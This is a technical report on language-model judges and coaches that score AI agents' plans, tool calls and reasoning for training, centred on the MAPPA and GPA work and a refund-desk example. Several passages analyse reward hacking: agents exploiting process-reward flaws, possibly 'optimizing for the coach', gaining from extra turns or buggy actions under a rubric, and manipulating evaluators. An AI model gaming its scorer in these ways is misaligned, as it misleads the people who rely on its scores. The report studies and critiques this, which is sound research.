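# Language models as coaches for AI agents: scoring plans, execution and reasoning, and feeding the scores back

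## Agents, the records they leave, and model judges

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, usually calls to software tools, and reading the results. It leaves a record of what it planned, what it did and what happened. A second language model, called a judge, can read that record and assess the work. A judge is called a coach if its assessments are used to improve the agent. Judging is already available as a product. OpenAI lets developers grade their agents' records, and says these records help explain why an agent succeeds or fails better than black-box tests do.

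### One refund

Take an agent at the support desk of an online shop. A customer wants her money back on an €80 order. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated desk of this kind for testing judges, with seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility before moving any money, refund exactly the authorised amount, and reply. If the customer turns out not to be eligible, the agent must escalate the case instead. A clean run looks like this:

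| Step | Action | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer`, with her email address | her account |
| 2 | `lookup_order`, with the order number | the item, its owner, the price of €80 |
| 3 | `get_policy`, with the item's code | 30-day window, no restocking fee |
| 4 | `check_eligibility`, with the order number | eligible, up to €80 |
| 5 | `issue_refund`, €80 | success |
| 6 | `reply`, telling her the refund is on its way | success |

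Each tool call is an action, and what the software returns is the tool result. The agent may write a plan before the first call, and it usually writes some reasoning between calls. The trajectory is the whole record of the run: the task, plan, reasoning, actions, tool results, and final reply.

An agent's reply may not match the result of its work. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "outcome" only for the final state of the environment. When a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

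Suppose the agent skips step 4. Mohammadi's refund tool pays out anyway, as a real payment system would. The customer gets the right €80 and the same message, and only the trajectory shows that the agent never checked whether she was entitled to the money. This is a silent fault, an error in the process that leaves the required result intact.

### How a model judge works

A model judge is mostly a prompt. Mohammadi's prompt begins with instructions that cast the model as an auditor of a customer-support agent. The rubric, which contains the criteria the judge should apply, comes next. It consists of the shop's own procedure in eight numbered lines and a list of six fault types with short definitions, such as acting against something an earlier tool result had established. The material to assess follows the rubric, with three lines for each step (reasoning, call, result) and then the final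 reply.

The prompt also fixes the form of the answer. The judge first writes a rationale, going through the steps and saying whether each was appropriate. It then gives its verdict: faulty or not, the first step that went wrong, the type of fault, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. A language model writes from left to right, so a verdict that comes last can draw on the reasoning before it. However, Mohammadi points out that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it decided.

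The judge's input is a separate choice. A second version of the same judge receives only the customer's request and the agent's reply, with an instruction not to treat the missing steps as evidence of failure. This version receives the same text for the run without the eligibility check as for the clean run, so no judge, however capable, could use it to tell the two apart.

The reply-only judge gives an outcome score, which rates only the final result (or, strictly, the agent's account of it). A process score rates how the agent worked. It can be given per action, with a number for each of the six steps, or per trajectory, with one number for the whole run. The reward model in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives each trajectory a score between 0 and 1 and writes a critique of what was wrong in the work. A single number is easier to use but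 doesn't identify which action was to blame. Working that out is called credit assignment.

Action scores can be combined into a trajectory score, but the choice of rule matters. One natural rule is to multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. If each probability is 0.95, a run of six steps scores 0.74, while a run of sixty steps, a modest length for a current agent, scores 0.05. A long, careful run can therefore score lower than a short, sloppy one.

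Process scores can also come from code. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a refund task with several graders. Code checks that the database lists the refund as processed, that the agent called the identity check, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A model with a rubric judges what code can't easily check, such as whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. The guide recommends using deterministic checks wherever possible and models where necessary.

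### Rewards, advantages and two kinds of critic

One way to use a judge's scores is reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. In the version now common for language models, the agent makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt receives a reward, R. The training algorithm then works out an advantage for each attempt, meaning how much better it did than the others in its group:

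A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

Here R_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The formula comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

Suppose the agent tries the refund eight times and the reward is 1 for the right final amount and 0 otherwise. If four attempts succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so successes get an advantage of +1 and failures get −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

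If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight pay out the right amount, even if three of them skipped the eligibility check. Fan and colleagues similarly object that an outcome reward treats a run that goes wrong only at its last step as a total failure. Process scores are useful for training mainly because they can distinguish between attempts that get the same outcome score.

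*DeepSeekMath* also has a version that uses a score for each step. It normalises the step scores over the whole group and credits each piece of text with the sum of the scores from that point on, so an early step also gets credit or blame for what follows. Both versions assume that the attempts in a group started from the same input. That fails when agents work in sequence, because the second agent's input depends on the first agent's output. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) therefore normalises over the whole training batch instead of the group.

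The word "critic" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. In classical reinforcement learning, the "actor" chooses actions and the "critic" is a learned function that estimates how much reward is still to come, without using a rubric or giving an explanation. PPO, the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* builds on, needs such a critic, typically another model about as large as the one being trained. GRPO removes the need for this extra model by using the group's average reward as the baseline. Other papers use "critic" for something much closer to a judge. For example, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) describes "critic models" as language models that evaluate the correctness of reasoning.

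### From marking mathematics to judging agents

Process scoring of language models began with school mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate human solutions step by step. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3% respectively.

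Human annotators read 200 right-answer solutions from each model and found at least one wrong reasoning step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's. These figures are noisy. The first would be 8% if both annotators had to object to a solution, and 32% if only one did. But the errors are easy to recognise. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

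In the same experiments, a reward model (a model trained to predict how good an answer is) that had learned only from final answers agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. It had apparently learned to check the steps because that was an easier way to predict whether the answer was right. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. An agent handling refunds, by contrast, can skip the eligibility check and still give the right amount whenever the customer happens to be eligible.

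*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder competition problems and at much larger scale. Human labellers at OpenAI marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model built on GPT-4 and trained on those labels then picked the most promising solution from many candidates for each of 500 test problems. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time, and it beat a reward model trained on final answers at every number of candidates tried. The two training sets differed, so the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, using the large process model in place of human labellers, and step-level supervision again gave better results. All these experiments tested choosing among finished solutions, and the team deliberately did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote them.

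The idea is harder to apply to agents. A step in a proof either follows or doesn't, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action by an agent is not clear-cut, and that trainers have had to estimate it from how the run turned out. For example, looking up an order a second time might be wasteful or prudent.

Meanwhile, a second line of work used capable general models as judges without special training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models of the time agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers in more than 80% of cases, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. The models were judging single answers that involved no tools or intermediate steps.

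Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, brought this approach to agents and argued for assessing the full trajectory of thought and action. They gave 55 small AI-development tasks, with 365 requirements in total, to three coding agents running on GPT-4o. Three human experts spent 86.5 hours deciding which requirements each agent had met and settling their disagreements. A plain model judge matched the experts' consensus on roughly 70% of the requirements. A judge that could map the project and open its files matched the consensus on roughly 90%, took about two hours and cost about $31.

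Zhuge and colleagues added the judge's abilities one at a time for one of the three agents. Agreement rose from 65% to 90% as the judge gained a map of the project and the ability to read files and find the relevant ones. Adding extracts from the trajectory then made no difference for this agent, but it raised agreement by about three points for each of the other two. The judge mostly checked the product, so the study is good evidence for letting judges look things up, but weaker evidence that they can assess how an agent worked.

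By November 2026 judges of this type had their own literature. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the ordinary model judge as a function of the item being assessed and its context. Such a judge can't use information missing from both. That information may be a fact about the environment, such as whether the payment system really holds the refund, or a fact about the world that the model doesn't know. A judge with tools can query the database or find the document before deciding. The survey compared five judges with tools on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly test agreement with preferences, which is a poor test of a judge whose strength is finding evidence.

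### The case for process scoring

The argument for scoring how agents work, and for feeding the scores back to them, rests on three premises:

1. Results alone do not show how well the work was done.
2. A model reading the record can tell good steps from bad.
3. Feeding its assessments back makes agents better.

The face masks and the skipped eligibility check both support the first premise. The reverse also happens, when an agent does everything properly but the payment system is down. The main objection comes from Anthropic's practical experience. It found that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't foresee, and it advises that grading the product is often better than grading the path. One of its models "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer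 better. This is a stronger objection to rigid checklists than to a judge that assesses whether a step was sensible, but it does limit the premise. Uesato and colleagues give a reasonable rule, which is to use outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest. The refund amount is a reliable measure, but it is incomplete if the shop also cares that someone checked eligibility.

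The second premise is an empirical claim about particular judges, and the early evidence for it is indirect. Lightman and colleagues trained their scorer on 800,000 human labels in mathematics, where steps are right or wrong. A general model given a page of refund rules has neither advantage. However, the models available in late 2026 are far stronger than those in any of the early studies.

The third premise doesn't follow from the second, because an agent trained on a judge's scores will learn to do whatever the judge overrates, including things that ordinary runs would not have revealed. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on the output of process reward models can exploit systematic flaws in them without reasoning any better. To address this, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned scorer with programmatic checks on each step, which is attractive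 where such checks exist.

Some early evidence supports the premise. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model against a reward model instead of directly against final answers, the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They also argue, though they had not tested it, that scoring each action on its own merits makes an agent safer, because it gains nothing by manipulating its users or evaluators to score better later. But if training credits each action with the scores of later ones, as the step-level version of GRPO does, the agent again has a reason to care about its future scores.

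## What a coach is, and how one scores every action

A judge becomes a coach when somebody uses its assessments to improve the agent. Researchers who put "coach" in a system's name usually mean something narrower, and their definitions differ.

### Three definitions and a hard case

Li and colleagues use the term "coach" for the scorer in MAPPA, their method for training several agents at once on process scores. They define a judge as rating final outputs against a fixed rubric, and a coach as rating each action in context, considering the agent's role and what it had to work with. An agent that receives damaged data and reports the problem should score well even if the run fails. In practice, the two roles overlap. Mohammadi's auditor of refund runs reads every step but is called a judge, and MAPPA's own coach uses a fixed rubric on its data-science tasks.

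Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, instead distinguish a coach from a judge by what the model receives in training. The same language model, using the same rubric, is a judge if training uses only its score and a coach if training uses written guidance based on its assessment. Their coach reads single answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a travel guide chapter. These answers have no intermediate actions to rate, so the coach would fail Li and colleagues' test.

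*Agent-as-a-Coach* requires a coach to have memory. An ordinary judge is stateless, meaning that each assessment is a separate call to a model without access to its earlier scores. A coach can look up its own scoring history and adjust.

MAPPA's coach is hard to classify. It writes critiques of several paragraphs, with separate remarks on an agent's strategy and code, but Li and colleagues train only on the numerical score. It is a coach by their definition but a judge by Ye and colleagues', and it lacks the memory that *Agent-as-a-Coach* requires. The README for the *MAPPA* code describes the second agent as seeing the first agent's output "+ coach feedback", but this is probably a mistake, since the agents' published prompts have no place for such feedback.

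Ye and colleagues' test is the most informative about what an agent can learn, because an agent can't learn from written feedback it never receives. A MAPPA agent that gets 0.6 for a script with one serious bug isn't told which line to change. It has to find out by trying other scripts and seeing how they score. But the test is awkward as a definition, because the same model with the same output counts as a judge or a coach depending on what the training code discards. It is simpler to keep the broad sense of "coach" and ask separately what a given coach rates, what it passes on and what it stores. *WebCoach*, for example, stores a web-browsing agent's earlier runs rather than the coach's scores, and gives the agent advice while it works, without retraining it.

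### Two pipelines of three agents

Li and colleagues tested MAPPA on two pipelines, each with three agents working in sequence. The agents start as copies of one small model and then train separately, so that training one can't damage what another has learned.

The mathematics pipeline works on problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. A Problem Solver drafts a solution, a Code Executor can write and run Python to check it, and a Verifier gives the final answer, the only one that counts. Each agent has about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) for its output, including its private reasoning, and the system cuts off anything longer. The coach is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model.

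The data-science pipeline works on tasks from DSBench, a benchmark modelled on prediction competitions from the website Kaggle. A Data Engineer cleans the data and must save three files, `X_train.pkl`, `y_train.pkl` and `X_test.pkl`. A Modeler trains a predictive model on the first two and saves it as `model.pkl`. An Analyst applies that model to `X_test.pkl` and writes the predictions to `submission.csv`. The coach here was a larger model, identified as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the paper's main text but as Gemini 3 Pro in its table of settings.

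### What the coach reads and what it writes

The coach scores one action at a time. It sees the agent's role, the input the agent had, what the agent wrote, and what the tools returned, including any error messages. Li and colleagues expect that weaker models can also do this, though with noisier scores, because criticising an action afterwards is easier than choosing it. They did not test this, and in a forum post about the project, *How to train any multiagent systems end to end from AI*, they list how weak a coach can be as an open question.

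For the last action of the last agent, the coach also receives the right answer or the measured quality of the predictions. Li and colleagues present MAPPA as a method that can work without this information, and its design allows that, but both of their experiments supplied it. The experiments therefore combine process scores with some outcome scoring at the end of each run.

The prompt for mathematics is short. The coach mainly judges how much the output helps the whole system succeed, given the agent's role and the information it had. It gives a score from 0 ("terrible") to 10 ("perfect"), and the prompt doesn't describe the levels in between. Li and colleagues found that this scale worked better than decimals between 0 and 1. They suspect this is because ratings out of ten are more common in the models' training text. For training, they convert the score to a number between 0 and 1.

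In the critiques that Li and colleagues publish, the coach gives the score on the first line and the explanation after it. This order is a weakness, because the reasoning in the explanation can't have influenced the score unless the model had already worked through it in private reasoning, which Gemini 2.5 models can do.

On data-science tasks the coach gets a proper rubric:

| Score | Description in the prompt, condensed |
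|---|---|
| 10 | exceptional, beyond expectations |
| 8–9 | code ran, all required files saved, sound method |
| 6–7 | code ran, most files saved, minor issues |
| 4–5 | the agent tried, but its code had errors |
| 2–3 | code crashed because of upstream failures |
| 0–1 | no useful output |

The Analyst's score also has a ceiling that depends on how good the final predictions are. In classification tasks, the model predicts a category, such as whether a patient will have a stroke, and the measure is ROC-AUC. This is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In regression tasks, the model predicts a quantity, such as a price, and the measure is RMSE. This is the typical size of the errors, which the prompt expresses as a percentage of the range of true values.

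| Highest score allowed | Classification (ROC-AUC) | Regression (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.85 or more | under 10% |
| 8 | 0.75–0.85 | 10–25% |
| 6 | 0.65–0.75 | 25–50% |
| 4 | 0.55–0.65 | over 50% |
| 3 | under 0.55 | – |

Li and colleagues let the coach choose and weigh the measures, partly to stop agents from improving one at the expense of the others. Their project page, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, gives the example of a model with 89% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.23. F1 is low when a model misses most of the cases it should find or raises many false alarms. Averaging the two scores would make the model look decent, but the coach gives it 4 out of 10 because the model has mostly learned to predict the more common category.

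### Blame for a missing file

Suppose the Data Engineer saves its two training files but omits `X_test.pkl`. The Modeler doesn't need that file, so it trains and saves a model. The Analyst tries to load the missing file and crashes. An outcome reward gives all three agents the same failing score, although only the Data Engineer made a mistake.

For this situation, the coach's prompt lists the files that earlier agents saved and gives rules for assigning fault. If `X_test.pkl` is missing, the Data Engineer is at fault, and if `model.pkl` is missing, the Modeler is. If both files are there and the code still failed, the Analyst is at fault. In the example on the project page, the coach gives the Data Engineer 3, the Modeler 8, and the Analyst 6, and finds that the Analyst was not at fault.

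Those scores are sensible, but they don't follow from the rubric. The Analyst's code crashed because of an upstream failure, which the rubric scores at 2 to 3. An agent whose own code had errors gets 4 to 5, so an Analyst that wasn't at fault could raise its score by adding a bug. The Data Engineer's code ran and saved two of three files, which sounds more like a 6 than a 3. Either the coach overrode its instructions in both cases or the example comes from a different version of the prompt. The rubric also has no score for the best thing the Analyst could do here, which is to follow its own instructions to check the file list first and report anything missing. An Analyst that does this doesn't crash, but it doesn't produce a submission either.

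Anyone copying this prompt should change the 2–3 band. A coach that follows it exactly teaches the Analyst to avoid a correct action, which is the problem MAPPA was meant to solve.

In their forum post, Li and colleagues remark that credit assignment "just works", without rerunning a task with one agent behaving differently. That is fair for missing files, but only because the designers specified beforehand which agent had to produce which file. According to the published description, the coach scores the Data Engineer's action before any agent has crashed, and it can mark the action down because the prompt requires `X_test.pkl`. When it later scores the Analyst, it can avoid blaming the Analyst for the missing file, but it can't go back and lower an earlier score. If the Data Engineer saves every file but fills one with badly scaled numbers, it breaks no listed rule, so the coach has to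 notice the mistake by reading the code.

Li and colleagues see this limit. Their coach, they write, criticises everything an agent could improve without knowing which improvements matter. As a remedy they sketch "reward backpropagation", which they have not yet tried. The coach would first give each step t a process score p_t, as now. Once the result is in, it would start from the last step and work backwards, asking at each one how much of the result that step explains. It would credit or blame the step for that share, Δ_t, and pass the unexplained rest to the step before. The final reward would combine the two:

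f_t = α·p_t + β·Δ_t

The designer chooses the weights α and β, and the shares Δ_t should add up to roughly the value of the whole result. A tidy script that made no difference to the result would then get little beyond its process score. However, the coach would "subtract" explained from unexplained in words, so the scheme requires harder causal judgements than checking whether a file exists.

### From scores to training

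MAPPA turns the coach's scores into rewards with a small correction:

r_t = s_t − β·D_KL

Here s_t is the coach's score for action t, between 0 and 1. D_KL measures how far the agent has moved from the model it started as, and β (a separate constant from the one above) is 0.01. The correction discourages the agent from drifting into strange behaviour that happens to score well. Each action then gets a return, the sum of its own reward and all later ones in the same agent's part of the run:

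A_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text starts the sum one action later, which must be a mistake, because the last action would then have a return of zero whatever its score. Finally, the algorithm (REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO) subtracts the training batch's average return, taken across all agents and tasks, from each action's return and divides the result by the standard deviation.

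In three of the published critiques, the coach gave 0.8 to a geometry solver that got stuck after correcting itself, 0.6 to a Data Engineer whose code silently discarded its own new features, and 0.1 to an Analyst that ignored the trained model it had received. The Analyst tried to train another model from variables that its script never defined. It also refitted an encoder, which turns categories into numbers, on the test data, so the numbers no longer matched those used in training.

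Now suppose that a single run produced these scores, that the batch contained nothing else, and that the small correction is zero. The result depends on who took the actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach's score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Return if one agent took all three | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Normalised | +1.28 | −0.12 | −1.16 |
| Return if three agents took one each | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
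| Normalised | +1.02 | +0.34 | −1.36 |

The second action has the same score in both cases, but training discourages it when one agent takes all three actions and encourages it when three agents take one each. With one agent, the first action is also credited for the two after it, which raises the average that the second is compared against. With three agents, no agent is credited for another's later actions, so an agent gets no direct credit for helping a later one unless the coach predicted the benefit and included it in the score.

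Because the scores are never negative, adding them up rewards an agent for taking more turns. An agent that finishes its job in one action scored 0.9 has a return of 0.9, while an agent that spreads the job over three actions scored 0.5 each has a return of 1.5 for the first action. Li and colleagues limit the Data Engineer to three turns, the Modeler to five and the Analyst to two, but they don't report whether agents learned to use up their turns. Subtracting a fixed pass mark from each score would weaken the incentive, since extra actions scored below the mark would then lower the return.

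Normalising over the whole batch, as MAPPA does, is one way to handle agents whose inputs differ. *GeoMind* (2026), a system that classifies rock types with several cooperating modules, instead keeps GRPO's groups but computes a separate average for each module, and it makes smaller updates where the inputs within a group have diverged. An attempt at planning is then compared only with other attempts at planning, whereas MAPPA compares a Data Engineer's return with a Modeler's, and a return on an easy task with one on a hard task.

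### Results

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained on 512 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. They tested on the 30 AIME problems of 2025 and on 32 from the AMC, a slightly easier competition, with four attempts at each problem.

| Model in all three roles | Test | Before training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AMC | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME | 24.2% | 29.2% |
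| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 49.2% | 66.7% |

The numbers in the model names are parameters in billions, so these models are very small by the standards of late 2026. In another experiment with Qwen3-4B, each agent saw only the previous agent's output. The scores started lower, and the gains shrank to 3.9 points on the AMC and 5.8 on the AIME.

Each result comes from a single training run, and each figure in the last column is from the best checkpoint, a saved state of the model that the team picked using the test scores. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method look better than it is. The 17.5-point gain on the AIME is 21 more correct attempts out of 120, which is probably too many to come from a lucky pick. The 5-point gain is six more, which could be luck.

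The experiments can't show that scoring every action caused the gains, because there was no comparison run in which the same agents trained on final answers alone. During training, Qwen3-4B's answers became shorter and its Code Executor ran code more often. Since anything beyond 4,000 tokens was lost, and the coach's prompt told it to consider whether the agent had stayed within that limit, part of the improvement may come from agents learning to finish within it. They might have learned that from a reward for correct answers too.

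The data-science results have less evidence behind them. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B agents on 64 tasks and tested them on six others, four classification and two regression. The success rate rose from 50.0% before training to 66.7% at the best checkpoint. The project page lists four trials per task, or 24 runs in total, so the gain is from 12 successful runs to 16. The paper lists two trials per task, but its percentages only fit four.

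The team evaluated 42 checkpoints and reported the one with the highest success rate. If each run had an even chance of success and training changed nothing, a checkpoint would reach 16 successes about 8% of the time, so about three of the 42 would get there by luck. Luck has a smaller effect in practice because some tasks are reliably easy or hard, but the success rate alone is still weak evidence that the agents improved.

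The quality measures are somewhat better evidence. Average accuracy on the classification tasks rose from 0.583 to 0.719, counting a failed run as a coin toss, which is a larger rise than two extra successful runs would produce on their own. Average error on the regression tasks fell from 24.9% to 14.6%, but nearly all of that improvement comes from two more runs producing a submission. A failed run counts as an error of 50%, and working backwards, the error in runs that succeeded was about 9.8% before and 9.5% after.

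The coach costs little compared with the rest of the run. Li and colleagues estimate $50 to $150 in coach fees for a mathematics run of 8 to 12 hours on eight H100 chips, although waiting for the coach's replies took more of that time than anything else.

### The drift towards regression

The best data-science checkpoint came at epoch 11, after 11 passes through the training tasks. When Li and colleagues continued training to epoch 21, regression held its success rate and its error fell further, from 9.5% to 8.0%, but classification fell back to its starting level. The coach gave every agent a higher average score on regression than on classification at every stage, by 0.51 to 1.80 points out of 10. The table lists these gaps alongside the number of successful test runs, calculated from the reported percentages.

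| | Before training | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful classification runs | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Successful regression runs | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Regression's lead in score: Data Engineer | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Regression's lead in score: Modeler | 0.51 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Regression's lead in score: Analyst | 1.80 | 1.17 | 0.77 |

In the paper, Li and colleagues suspect that the coach was biased towards regression and that the agents learned to exploit that bias. The forum post presents this hypothesis as a finding, saying that the agents "optimized for the coach, not the task".

 

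The published comparison can't establish that much, because it compares average scores without checking that the work was equally good. Regression runs succeeded more often. Their lead in success rate grew from about 19 percentage points before training to 31 at epoch 11 and 44 at epoch 21, and their lead in the Data Engineer's scores grew with it. A fair coach would also have given higher scores to work that was going better. But this explanation fits the Analyst badly, because the regression runs' lead in the Analyst's scores shrank while their lead in success rate grew.

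The ceilings on the Analyst's score are another possible cause, because a model that has learned nothing faces a lower ceiling in classification than in regression. A classifier that guesses has a ROC-AUC of about 0.5, which limits the Analyst's score to 3. A regression model that always predicts the average has an error of about 29% of the range if the true values are evenly spread, which allows a 6. If the values follow a bell curve that spans six standard deviations, the error is about 17%, which allows an 8. The Analyst did have the largest gap before training, as one would expect if the ceilings mattered. But the ceilings don't apply to the Data Engineer or the Modeler, so their gaps need some other explanation.

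It is also unclear how agents could exploit a preference for regression. They don't choose their tasks, and the README for the *MAPPA* code describes sampling that keeps the mix of task types steady. If every regression action earned the same bonus, the bonus wouldn't favour any action over another, and its effect on training would average out to zero over many samples.

With few samples, it doesn't average out as well. MAPPA makes two attempts at each task and compares every return with the average of the whole batch. A typical regression action then has an above-average return and a typical classification action a below-average one, so each update strengthens whatever the agent did on regression tasks and weakens whatever it did on classification tasks. That could make classification runs less reliable without any agent "discovering" a preference. It would also fit another of Li and colleagues'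 observations, that fewer classification runs succeeded late in training but those that did were as good as before.

The fall in classification between epochs 11 and 21 is only two runs out of 16, so it may not need this much explanation. The score gaps are harder to dismiss. They most likely come from a mixture of better work on regression, more generous ceilings for the Analyst, and perhaps some real bias in the coach. A second training run with a separate average for each task type would help to show whether the gap in scores caused the drift. If the drift disappeared, the gap was the cause.

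### A coach that remembers its scores

Li and colleagues attribute the drift partly to the coach's lack of memory. It scored each action in isolation, without information that its scores were being used to train agents, so it could not detect a lopsided pattern. They imagine a coach that detects it has scored regression 1.2 points higher on average and checks whether it is creating an imbalance. Such a coach could also plan the training, rewarding agents first for finishing the work and later for doing it well.

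*Agent-as-a-Coach* describes such a system, in which the coach is itself an agent with tools and a lasting memory. Before scoring, it can query its past scores and running statistics, check for bias between task types, and read its own notes on how strict to be. The preliminary test used the same setting as MAPPA, a three-agent data-science pipeline of Qwen3-4B models on DSBench. Performance on classification and regression oscillated in opposite directions. The abstract presents this as "adaptive rebalancing" that a stateless judge could not produce, and gives no success rate.

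Oscillation suggests that the coach's corrections had some effect, but not that they helped. A coach that overcorrects, first favouring one kind of task and then the other, would produce the same pattern. A useful result would be for the classification rate to recover while the regression rate stays the same.

Memory also brings risks. A mistaken note about how strict to be can affect every later score, whereas a stateless judge's mistake affects only the action it was judging. The survey by You and colleagues treats the memory module in Zhuge and colleagues' judge as a cautionary example, one that brings limited benefit and may spread errors. Evening out the averages would also mark down good work if regression scored higher because the work was better. The coach can see from its scoring history that the averages differ, but to know whether they should, it needs a measure of quality that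 doesn't come from its own scores, such as how many runs of each kind produced a working submission.

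## Scoring the plan and the execution separately

MAPPA's coach gives each action a single score. Two of its published critiques, of actions that both scored 0.6, show how much information that score can leave out.

One was by the Data Engineer that was preparing health data for predicting strokes. It planned sensible steps in a sensible order and thought of two useful new variables, an age group and a ratio of body-mass index to age. But its code listed the columns to process before it created those two, so the processing step silently dropped them. Li and colleagues print the full critique, including its conclusion that "the plan was excellent, but the execution was flawed".

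The other was by a Problem Solver that had to count the ways of colouring the 12 line segments in a two-by-two grid of squares. It planned to go through every colouring of the four inner segments, count the ways to colour the eight outer ones in each case, and add up the results. The coach called this strategy excellent and approved of the calculation that followed. But the agent had wrongly assumed that the left and right columns were independent, when the inner segments connect them.

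The Data Engineer needs to check the order of operations in its code, and the Problem Solver needs to check its assumptions, but neither can learn this from a score of 0.6. The score also applies to the whole action, so if it leads to a below-average return, training makes the excellent plan less likely along with the bug.

### The seven GPA measures

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the assessment into seven measures. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action, meaning what the user wanted, what the agent planned and what it did. The measures are based on the idea that agents fail within or between these three.

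| Measure | What the judge asks |
|---|---|
| Goal fulfilment | Does the finished work satisfy the user's goal? |
| Plan quality | Is the plan the best route to the goal, with the fewest workable subtasks, the best available tool for each and the right amount of detail? If the agent replanned, does the new plan deal with whatever prompted the change? |
| Tool selection | Did the agent choose the most suitable tool for each subtask, obey instructions about tools, and avoid tools where it needed none? |
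| Plan adherence | Do the actions carry out each step of the plan, or of the revised plan, however good or bad it is? |
| Tool calling | Are the inputs to each call valid and sensible, are its preconditions met, and did the agent read the result correctly? |
| Logical consistency | Does each step rest on what came before? Did the agent follow its system instructions, acknowledge and recover from errors, and finish its own to-do items? |
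| Execution efficiency | Was the whole route direct, without redundant steps or wasted resources, whatever the plan was? |

Each measure has its own judge, a separate call to a model with its own prompt. The judge gives a score from 0 to 3. The prompts define 0 and 3 in detail and the levels in between fairly loosely. Jia and colleagues tested six of the judges, all except the one for goal fulfilment.

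On these measures, the Data Engineer's action in MAPPA should score high on plan quality but low on tool calling, because the code did not do what the agent intended. The Problem Solver's action should score high on plan quality and plan adherence but low on logical consistency.

### Four cases at the refund desk

We can use the support agent from the start of this report to check whether the measures separate planning from execution. Suppose the customer is eligible for her €80 and the agent writes a plan before it acts. The scores here follow from the definitions and are not measurements.

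| Case | Goal fulfilment | Plan quality | Plan adherence | Other low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan, badly executed: the plan has all six steps, but the agent refunds €8 | low | high | middling | tool calling |
| Bad plan, faithfully followed: the plan omits the eligibility check, and so does the agent | high | low | high | logical consistency, because the shop's procedure requires the check |
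| Bad plan, sensibly abandoned: the plan puts the refund before the check, but the agent checks first | high | low | low or middling | none |
| Right result, wasteful route: the agent looks up the same order five times | high | high | high | execution efficiency |

Each case gets its own pattern of scores, which a single number could not show. Under the efficiency prompt, a repeated lookup is not wasteful if it yields new information or uses a different method.

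An agent that abandons a bad plan is harder to score. GPA's adherence prompt gives full marks only if the agent justified its deviations and they were due to "unforeseen, external factors", which excludes deviating because the plan was bad from the start. Leaving out a planned step always counts against the agent, whatever the effect on the result. These rules are fine for diagnosis, since adherence is supposed to be independent of plan quality. But a coach that rewarded only adherence would reward an agent that followed a bad plan and skipped the eligibility check more than one that corrected its plan. It would be safer to reward adherence only when the plan judge has given the plan a good score.

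Bad plans hurt agents' performance. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. The runs used four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. SWE-agent's designers wrote this plan, so the study covers plans that agents are given rather than plans they write.

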